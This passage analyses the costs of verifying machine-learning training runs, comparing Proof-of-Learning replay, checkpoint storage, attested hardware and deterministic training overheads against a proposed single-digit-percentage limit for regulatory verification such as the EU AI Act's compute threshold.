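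A model owner who wants to prove authorship has different priorities, because it must keep records for every model it trains, but a verifier needs to replay the training only if someone disputes a model's origin. A slowdown of even a few percent applies to every run, whereas a replay that takes as much compute as the original training might be acceptable in a lawsuit over a valuable model. Jia and colleagues don't specify a percentage for the slowdown or the replay in their goals for Proof-of-Learning. Storage may be the tighter limit, since the owner of this model would have to keep 6 TB of checkpoints for as long as a dispute is possible.

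Regulators are mainly concerned with much larger runs. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of about $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and relies on developers to report their own totals. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verifying such runs is economically rational only if it adds no more than a single-digit percentage to the trainer's costs. A 5% overhead on a \$100 million run is \$5 million, while repeating the whole run costs another \$100 million and occupies thousands of GPUs.

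The argument is plausible for voluntary schemes, because a developer that accepts a large slowdown may fall behind competitors that don't. It is weaker for a legal requirement that applies equally to all developers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't present evidence of what developers would accept, so the single-digit limit is a judgment.

With the percentages from the Llama-1B job, one verifier meets requirement A at 8.4%, but no form of replay meets B within the limit. A regulator that caps total computation may not need B, since a trainer would have to hide many steps to exceed the cap by much. Attested hardware, at 10 to 13%, is slightly over the limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also object that only a few companies make the chips, which is a problem for an international agreement, and estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to reach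 regulators.

Their own design may not stay within single digits either. It depends on deterministic training, which slowed their 7-billion-parameter model by only 1.6% on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues measured a 49.5% slowdown from deterministic routines at the same model size and sequence length. The two tests used different GPUs, and Xia and colleagues trained only LoRA matrices on a single GPU. The choice of attention routine may also explain part of the gap, because the slowdown grew with sequence length in both studies. If large runs slowed by anywhere near 49.5%, deterministic training alone would exceed the single-digit limit.
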